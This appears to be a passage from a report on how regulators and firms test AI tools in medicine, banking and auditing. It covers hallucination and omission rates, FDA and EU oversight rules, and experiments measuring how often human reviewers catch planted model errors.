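| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

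By the calculation above, finding no hallucinations in 436 answers puts the rate below 0.7% with 95% confidence. If the evaluators caught only 60% of hallucinations, that limit rises to 1.1%. The developers chose the sample size to show a difference from ChatGPT's expected rate of 5%, which required only 203 answers from each tool. A test of that size can show that one tool hallucinates less often than another without showing that it hallucinates very rarely.

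MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports 333 SmartGuideline answers for the early version, not 413. The later report may have mistakenly included ChatGPT's 80 answers, which would bring the total to 413. If so, the omission rate would be 10.5%.

The omissions came partly from strict safety rules, which stopped the early version from answering if a doctor worded a question slightly differently. The later version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but still gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Testing only the first wording would not have revealed this failure.

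In this test, an omission meant that the tool gave no answer or wrongly said that it lacked the information. The MHRA report concludes that these cases carried no clinical risk because there was nothing for a doctor to act on. That slightly understates the risk, because a doctor without an answer may guess, though she at least knows she doesn't have one. It is more dangerous when an answer names the right drug for the condition but leaves out the reason this patient shouldn't take it, and the 1.1% figure doesn't include omissions of that kind.

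The comparison with ChatGPT also needs care. In 12 of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations, the evaluators found the information broadly correct but not supported by the source material. The questions also came from the guidelines and drug reference that SmartGuideline searches, so it had a better chance of finding an answer than it would with the questions doctors ask in practice.

The developers then multiplied a likelihood score by a severity score, using the higher of the hallucination and omission scores for both likelihood and severity. ChatGPT scored 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, a low one. But they gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity because they had found none, which doesn't show how harmful one would be. If they had given them the same severity as ChatGPT's, SmartGuideline would have scored 2 × 3 = 6.

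SmartGuideline also answered 1,000 questions ten times each. The wording varied, but on one measure the meaning of the answers was 97% similar. This is encouraging, though an average similarity score can hide a small difference that matters, such as 5 mg in one answer and 50 mg in another.

The simulation was a workshop in February 2025 where clinicians, regulators and AI experts discussed these problems. They agreed that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations, and recommended combining human and automated checks. They also wanted manufacturers to control model versions, and suggested setting a maximum hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the actual rate afterwards. The MHRA's account of the workshop gives no figure for that maximum and is not official policy. Some participants thought omissions could be at least as harmful as hallucinations, especially when clinicians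 don't know that something is missing.

Another Airlock project shows the limits of automated checks. Philips had a language model grade the conclusions of radiology reports. Two radiologists reviewed the grades and agreed with 75% of those for accuracy but only 65% of those for completeness. The model also gave higher grades to conclusions that included recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. A firm that uses such a model to check its 299 outputs should not assume that the model catches every error, and should be most careful about omissions.

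The MHRA followed the pilot with a second phase, which MHRA dates from April 2025 to March 2026.

### Bank models

American bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

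Under SR 26-2, validation generally takes place before a bank first uses a model. The bank checks whether the design makes sense, compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and keeps monitoring the model in use. It should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier won't reveal how they work. The agencies don't enforce the guidance itself, but they can act against a bank whose poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

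The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also narrowed the definition of a model, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The bank in the earlier example might use three tools to review the customer with the nine cash deposits. The first, a simple rule that flags deposits just under $10,000, is not a model under the guidance. The guidance would cover the second, a statistical program that scores how suspicious the customer is. It does not cover the third, a language model that summarises the file and recommends closing the alert, although this tool's errors may be the hardest to find. The Federal Reserve leaves the controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management.

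The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) says countries' approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk define a model more broadly and include qualitative outputs, so a tool that produces text can more easily count as a model. The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

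The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine inspections, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general wanted Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

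On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. The OCC explains that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers the others. It advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of failure rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

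According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may base the frequency and independence of its validation on how fast a system changes and how much its outputs vary. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm. This is sensible advice because a good average can easily hide a cluster of errors. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which sets no new requirements.

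An American bank that wants to close alerts on a language model's advice therefore has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. SR 26-2 recommends comparing other models' outputs with what later happened, but that is difficult here because a bank may never learn that it closed an alert wrongly. Investigators would have to rework a random sample of closed alerts. If they caught every error, 2,995 clean results would support an error rate below 0.1%. Even then, a bank that closes 50,000 alerts a year could be closing almost 50 of them wrongly.

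## Independent review: what the rules ask of the human reviewer

When testing can't establish enough confidence in a tool, someone has to check its individual outputs. Most of the rules assume there is a reviewer, but "checking" can mean anything from clicking a button to redoing the whole job. In the example of the nine cash deposits, a model recommends closing the alert because restaurants take a lot of cash.

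| What the analyst does | In the example | What her sign-off then means |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the output | She reads the recommendation and clicks "close". | Someone with authority accepted it. |
| Reviews the output | She opens the deposits and the customer's profile, and judges whether they justify closing the alert. | She compared the result with evidence. |
| Oversees the system as it runs | She sees that the agent has searched only this year's records, and tells it to go back further. | She could correct the work along the way. |
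| Redoes the work | She investigates the alert without looking at the recommendation, then compares the two. | She reached the same conclusion without the model. |

All four can leave the same entry in the bank's records: her name, the time and the word "approved".

The FRC uses "review" for checks on a finished output and "oversight" for checks on an agent at set points in its work, such as before a certain action. Oversight can stop an early error before later steps build on it, but a person who has approved every step may still not have read the result. In a review, the FRC wants the auditor to judge whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its intended use. She may need to form her own view of some or all of it. For instance, if a model lists the ways a company's accounts might be wrong, she might work out the main risks herself, which is close to redoing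 the work.

A review is independent if the reviewer judges the basis of an output and doesn't rely mainly on the output itself. This definition closely follows a test for medical software in American law.

### The four criteria for medical software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the rules on medical devices. Under those rules, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to clear or approve a product before a company can sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

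1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
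4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A single blood sugar result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The third criterion rules out software that advises patients directly or is meant to replace the doctor's judgement.

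The fourth criterion in effect lets the doctor's review replace the regulator's. If software meets all four criteria, the company doesn't have to show the FDA that its recommendations are sound. The government can still bring a particular product back under the device rules if it finds the software would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it has to issue a formal order first.

### What the doctor must be able to see

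To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor:

- the purpose of the software, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, why that information matters and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the method, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies
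- the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

The most important information should come first, so that the doctor isn't overwhelmed. None of this is binding, and a developer may use another approach that also enables independent review.

*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript published by the consultancy Innolitics, includes two FDA examples of tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient. The first, for cancer, meets the criterion because it identifies the full reports of the studies, summarises how strong each one is and shows which of them best match the patient. The second, for depression, is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient, so the doctor can't check the ranking.

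A third tool suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it also fails because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record or show the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation.

At a public briefing in March on FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a tool built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance doesn't explain how a developer would do this. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), calls the guidance silent on AI. That is nearly right, because the guidance mentions AI only as one example of a method that software might use.

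"Basis" can mean either the evidence that justifies a recommendation or whatever led the software to make it. A language model can supply the evidence by quoting a guideline, with its date, and showing how the patient fits it. The mammogram example suggests that the FDA also wants to see what led the software to its recommendation, but a model's account of its own reasons may leave out a real influence, such as the nurse's note about the man with chest pain. The doctor could still check the recommendation against the guideline and the patient. That is arguably all the statute requires, but the FDA hasn't settled whether it is enough.

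### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a doctor follows wrong advice, for example by sending the man home because the software suggests reflux. In an error of omission, she fails to act because nothing prompted her, for example by not ordering a heart test that the software didn't mention.

According to the FDA, the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the doctor doesn't have time to consider other information. The agency therefore holds that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, even if its recommendations are well explained. The FDA's list of devices includes a tool that uses reports of heart tracings and blood test results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. Software that helps a doctor tell reflux from a heart attack would probably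 be a device for the same reason.

The threshold for urgency is less clear. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may fall outside the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. But at the March briefing, the FDA said that some software that warns of harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device.

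Excluding emergencies makes sense, since a doctor treating a stroke has no time to read a clinical study. But a doctor with a full waiting room may not read it either, even if the decision could wait a week. In the examples that pass, the FDA simply expects the doctor to have enough time and training.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The four criteria are the same as before because they are part of the statute, but the FDA now applies them differently.

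In the 2022 version of the FDA guidance, which Innolitics transcribed as *FDA guidance clinical decision support software*, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. Urgency now matters only under the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach to such software unchanged.

The FDA changed its treatment of single recommendations more. In 2022 it wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer rather than a list, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Software that gave a single answer therefore failed the third criterion. Officially it still does, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA has also removed the warning about single answers and automation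 bias from the text.

As Covington explains, the old rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one made sense. Developers had fair reason to complain, since a doctor gains nothing from reading three bad alternatives. But the FDA doesn't explain how to decide that only one recommendation is appropriate, which is part of what the doctor is supposed to check. If a patient is having a heart attack and the software wrongly identifies reflux as the only plausible diagnosis, it will show only reflux, when a list could have alerted the doctor to the heart attack.

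### Intended review and actual review

A more basic weakness of the fourth criterion is that it concerns only what the software is meant to enable. Software that displays every study, input and limitation would still be exempt if a doctor accepted each recommendation in five seconds without opening any of them. The blog Docnotes, in *Clinical decision support* (2026), calls the principle sound but expects explanations to vary in quality in practice, and notes that automation bias is real.

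In the law's defence, a developer controls the software but not the doctor, whose conduct is a matter for licensing boards and courts. Even a careful doctor couldn't review a recommendation without the information behind it. But it still matters whether doctors do the review, because Congress removed the regulator's check on the assumption that they would do some checking themselves.

The guidance comes closest to requiring a test of this where it says that developers may need to perform usability tests. Asked at the briefing what kind of test would be suitable, the FDA had no specific recommendation, although it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. An obvious test would be to give doctors some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject, as researchers have done in experiments on human review.

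### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the American criterion, software that supports human review can escape regulation. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight for systems it already classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This requirement starts on the same dates as the Act's logging rules.

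Under Article 14, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. This covers more than the FDA's criterion, which is about the basis of particular recommendations. But Article 14 has no rule against urgent uses, so a tool that ranks emergency patients can comply.

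Both texts mention automation bias. The FDA uses it as a reason to keep software for urgent decisions under regulation, while Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. That is a weak requirement, because an analyst may know that people trust software too much and still click "close" on her sixtieth alert of the day. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank, not the provider, sets the analyst's workload. The Act does require deployers such as the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a generous reading of "support" might include enough time.

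The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although Article 14 allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The Act still doesn't specify what evidence the verifiers must look at.

### Reading the board minutes

The FRC is more specific in its board-minutes example, where the auditor must read the minutes as well as the model's summary. The tool summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter if in doubt. The auditor has to look more closely at the cited passages if a point conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of its risks. The FRC also suggests that this reviewer be someone who understands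 the company.

The FRC gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. A company's board minutes are 240 pages long, and a six-page summary of them has 40 citations, each to about half a page of the minutes. At two minutes a page, reading all the minutes takes eight hours. The table compares an auditor who reads only the summary, one who also reads the cited passages, and one who also reads all the minutes.

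| What is wrong with the summary | Summary only | Summary and cited passages | Summary and all the minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives two dates for the closure of a factory. | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |
| It reports a £5 million loan. The cited passage doesn't mention one. | Only if she already knows | Can find it | Can find it |
| It says the board "considered" closing the factory. In the cited passage, the board decides to close it. | Only if she already knows | Can find it | Can find it |
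| It cites April's approval of a takeover and leaves out October's decision to abandon it. | Only if she already knows | Only if she already knows | Can find it |
| It leaves out a customer's threat to sue over faulty goods. | Only if she already knows | Only if she already knows | Can find it |
| Reading time | 12 minutes | 52 minutes | 8 hours 12 minutes |
| Time saved, compared with reading the minutes without the tool | 7 hours 48 minutes | 7 hours 8 minutes | None (12 minutes lost) |

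The second auditor can find the false loan and the distorted decision by spending an extra 40 minutes reading the cited passages, which is well worth the time. Finding the last two errors takes more than seven further hours. Either could matter to the accounts, since the company may have to disclose the threatened lawsuit or set money aside for it.

The second auditor is in a similar position to a doctor using software that meets the FDA's fourth criterion, because both can check the sources the software selected. The doctor can also ask the patient in front of her about something the software left out. The FDA's recommendation that software point out missing data helps when a blood test that should be in the record isn't there, but not when an important note is missing and nothing indicated that it should exist.

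The FRC presents the tool mainly as a way to help the auditor concentrate on the most relevant parts and perhaps notice something she would have missed, rather than as a way to save time. She could save almost five hours by reading 40 important pages at normal speed and skimming the other 200 at 30 seconds each, which takes 3 hours and 12 minutes with the summary. But if she uses the summary to decide which pages are important, the threatened lawsuit will probably be on a page she skims.

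Another reason for the auditor to read the minutes carefully is that the firm in the FRC's example tolerates more errors when it tests the tool than it would if nobody had to read the minutes. If auditors stop reading them without saying so, the firm will be using a tool that it approved on the condition that they did.

Even a full reading of the minutes reveals only what they contain. The FRC therefore warns auditors not to treat the summary as a complete account of the company's year, and they must still do their other work on the company's risks.

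### Purolea

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The owner had told inspectors that she used AI agents to write the firm's drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. The FDA found that she had not reviewed these documents as the rules require.

The inspectors also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this legal requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. The FDA did not accept this excuse and called it overreliance on AI.

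AI was only a small part of the problems at Purolea. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and didn't test its ingredients adequately. It also sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. It would very probably have received a warning letter even if it hadn't used AI, so the case is poor evidence that AI makes drug manufacturing less safe.

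The missing process validation is a better example of an omission that a review of the output might not reveal. The owner could have read every document the agent wrote without noticing the gap, because she didn't know to look for it. The FDA told her that if she resumes production, an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for compliance. This will help only if that person knows the rules from a source other than the AI. The same quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed production records before the drugs went on sale. The FDA's other advice is therefore probably more useful, which was to hire a qualified consultant to examine the whole operation.

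### False references in replies to inspectors

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, described a similar problem in *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (29 June 2026). GxP is the collective name for the "good practice" rules on making and testing medicines. When inspectors find that a company has broken them, the company must explain in writing how it will put things right. The MHRA had received AI-generated replies that cited MHRA guidance that doesn't exist. Another reply ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the problems the inspectors had found.

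In one case that affected patient safety, the reply contained non-existent references and other false information. Specialists from several teams had to examine it, and the MHRA had to go through all the guidance it had previously issued. Dealing with the reply took over 20 hours instead of the usual 4 or so, and the errors delayed the correction of serious failures. This case shows how much harm a missing review can do, but it's unclear how often this happens because the MHRA doesn't reveal how many such replies it has received.

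The MHRA doesn't object to companies using AI for these replies. It requires that suitably experienced people review them, someone with authority signs them, and evidence supports their factual claims. Inspectors may reject a poor reply, inspect the company sooner, or refer it for possible regulatory action.

Companies may also declare that they used AI, mark the sections concerned and confirm that a person verified them, and inspectors will count this in their favour. The declaration has limited value because a company that approved the text without checking it can make it as easily as one that checked every reference. The MHRA can tell the difference only when it finds errors, which means its inspectors are doing the review that the company should have done.

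## Detection: how often reviewers catch model errors

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. The detection rate covers only the first kind of error, and a reviewer could bring it to 100% by rejecting everything. It therefore means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a bank's language model recommends what to do about 1,000 alerts and gets 4% of them wrong, and the analysts catch 60% of those errors. The bank then switches to a better model that gets only 2% wrong, but the analysts have come to trust it and now catch only 20% of its errors. With both models, they wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations.

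| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 20 |
| Errors the analysts catch | 24 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 48 | 49 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 33% | 8% |

By the formula for the residual error rate, 1.6% of recommendations are still wrong in both cases:

0.04 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.016.

Laxer review can cancel the whole benefit of a better model only if reviewers were already fairly good. When a model makes half as many errors, the share that reviewers miss has to double to cancel the gain, as it does here from 40% to 80%. If reviewers already miss more than half, that share can't double, so the better model leaves fewer errors even if they stop checking altogether.

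One reason analysts might relax is that, with the better model, about 12 of every 13 objections are mistaken (last row of the table). An analyst may reasonably conclude that objecting is not worth the trouble.

The formula leaves out errors that false alarms can cause. If the analysts replace a right recommendation with a wrong one in a quarter of the old model's 48 false alarms, they add 12 errors, raising the number that remain from 16 to 28.

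A bank can't calculate its detection rate from its own records, because they don't show the errors its analysts missed. If analysts changed four recommendations for good reason, for example, the model may have made only those four errors or many more. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

### The Lahore trial

Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, ran a randomised trial of this kind with 44 doctors between June and August 2025. Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered the design in advance in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

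Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference works and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The 22 doctors in the control group were offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

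Three doctors scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the diagnosis the participating doctor put first, and sensible next steps.

| | Control group | Group with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
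| Correct diagnosis put first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the score by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. On the same assumption, and using the unadjusted figures, the doctors still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, despite the wrong recommendation.

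The trial shows convincingly that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among doctors with training. It is less clear how much of the 14-point difference came from automation bias, because the control group had sound advice on six cases and the other group on only three. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than the control group. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the effect of automation bias from the effect of having less sound advice, and shown whether the doctors would have done better with no AI.

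Nor does it give a detection rate. The researchers scored the diagnosis, and a doctor who never opened a faulty recommendation could avoid its error without detecting anything. Since every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it did not remove the problem. (A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy.)

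The researchers also chose how many errors to plant, so the trial doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors itself. A hospital can't estimate the harm to its own patients from the 14 points alone. It would also need the error rate of its own tool on its own cases, which validation could supply.

### Doctors who answered patients' messages

A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring detection. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages. Four of the drafts (22%) contained serious errors. On average, each doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and caught about a third, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the paper. About 15% of all the replies were therefore still wrong after review.

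Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Five noticed that the reply about the child did not mention possible diabetes. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

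Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any changes. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it. An edit therefore doesn't show that the reviewer found the important error. In the software contract, too, the senior auditor corrected the revenue figure but missed the refund.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. The experiment had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made alone. They would probably not have misspelt the drug name without a draft to copy, but some might still have mistaken the diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. With only 20 doctors and four errors, the detection rate of one third is also imprecise.

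Even so, it changes the lesson of the bank example. If doctors already miss two thirds of errors, a model that makes half as many will leave fewer after review, even if the doctors catch none of them. To halve the remaining errors through review alone, the doctors would have to raise their detection rate from about 33% to 67%.

### Auditors and compliance analysts

No published experiment seems to have tested whether auditors catch errors planted in a language model's work. The closest involved conventional software. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% decided that it needed more work and went to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited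 it from someone else.

An auditor who uses a language model's summary also inherits work, so the same drop in scepticism is plausible. But auditors may treat a colleague's analysis differently depending on that colleague's reputation. Even the auditors who had built their own analysis did not pursue the warning sign almost half the time, a failure unrelated to AI.

Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation makes auditors less motivated and that their judgement then suffers. Their research proposal, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, describes two experiments to test this but contains no results.

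Other research found auditors too reluctant to use AI. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on how much auditors rely on AI-supported advice from specialists. The researchers, writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), found that highly experienced auditors ranked data analysis and IT among their weakest skills, and suggest that these auditors may feel threatened when firms promote those skills. An auditor who rejects sound advice for this reason raises the false alarm rate.

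There is even less evidence on compliance analysts. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports drafted by an AI system. They gave the drafts 70% for completeness and estimated that using them saved 61% of their time. The ratings show that the investigators saw gaps in the drafts, but nobody planted errors or counted how many the investigators missed. A draft that is 70% complete leaves a lot for reviewers to find, and working faster may leave them less time to find it.

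*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their bank accounts. A language model writes a short explanation of why each customer looks suspicious. Analysts said these explanations took less effort to work through and let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation. This is a sensible use of their time if the explanations are right, but if the model leaves out the suspicious facts, the alert will look implausible, and the analyst may close it without the investigation that would have revealed the omission.

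*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review that covers *Co-Investigator AI* among other systems, concludes that current evaluations largely omit tests with human users. A bank that cites its analysts' review to justify using a model therefore has almost no published evidence on how well such review works, and would have to measure it itself.

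### Evidence from everyday work

Experiments with planted errors may not reflect what people do in ordinary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used logs from a large New York health system to examine how 75 clinicians handled AI-drafted replies between October 2023 and August 2024. The clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

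*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in other live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The doctors in Biro's study may therefore have been more accepting than doctors at work, who can ignore a draft and write their own reply. But neither source reports how many errors remained in the messages patients received, and an edited message can still contain the original mistake.

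Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI draft than writing the reply themselves. If so, doctors can save time with the tool only by checking drafts less thoroughly, and a hospital that introduced it to save time has given them a reason to do so.

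The largest field measurement of review comes from science. Zhao and colleagues followed invented references into journals and found that most remained after peer review and editing. This is weak evidence about auditors, because peer reviewers rarely see it as their job to look up references. But it does show that several competent people can miss an easily checked error if none of them is responsible for checking it.

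Company surveys are much weaker evidence. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of executives in an August survey said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or an external audience. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) seems to describe the same survey, but its headline omits the board and presents all the errors as having reached outsiders, which is more serious.

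The survey shows that some errors get past review, but the 26% can't be converted into a detection rate. It is the share of executives who answered "yes", so a company with one bad figure in 10,000 documents counts the same as a company with 500. The survey also counts only errors that someone eventually found, so executives at a company with thorough internal audits are more likely to answer "yes" than those at a careless one.

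In an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, four in five reported that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that these are executives' reports, not an independent audit. An incident reaching the board might be a good sign, because it can mean someone noticed the problem and reported it.

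*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) describes another survey, in which compliance teams that skipped checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. Skipped checks may have caused some of the fines, but a badly run team is also more likely to skip checks and to break rules unrelated to AI.

### Rare errors and heavy workloads

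Errors were common in these experiments, appearing in half of the cases in Lahore and 22% of the drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. A tool that a firm has validated should make far fewer, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Biro and colleagues similarly suspected that the 14 sound drafts may have made their doctors less alert to the four faulty ones.

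Reviewers can miss more errors when they believe errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked draft client briefs, 30% of which contained an error. The reviewers appear to have been language models, not people, so the result is only suggestive. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told that the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

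In the experiment, less checking saved 21 minutes per brief, but each wrong figure took 600 minutes to deal with later, an average of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes per brief. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a wrong figure took less than about 95 minutes to deal with. The consequences of an undetected heart attack or a wrong audit opinion are a good deal more serious than 95 minutes of extra work.

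*Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can overstate detection, because a person who plants an error may make it more conspicuous than a model would. But doctors in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, and may be less careful than they would be at work. Real detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in the experiments, although errors are rarer in real work, which probably lowers detection.

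Reviewers check less when they are short of time. A compliance analyst who must clear 60 alerts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including writing down her reasons. In a Boston University experiment with deadlines, reported by Scientific American, some participants said the time limit made them verify less. Participants also checked the model's answers to maths problems particularly rarely, because some of them already believed that AI is good at maths.

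People also check less when nobody seems to care about errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions research on service workers, whose main reason for not validating AI output was that no one was paying attention to the errors. Auditors and doctors work under more scrutiny, but an inspector may look at one file in a hundred, and a wrongly closed alert may never be discovered.

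### Experience

More experienced reviewers catch more errors, though fewer than one might hope. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

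| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

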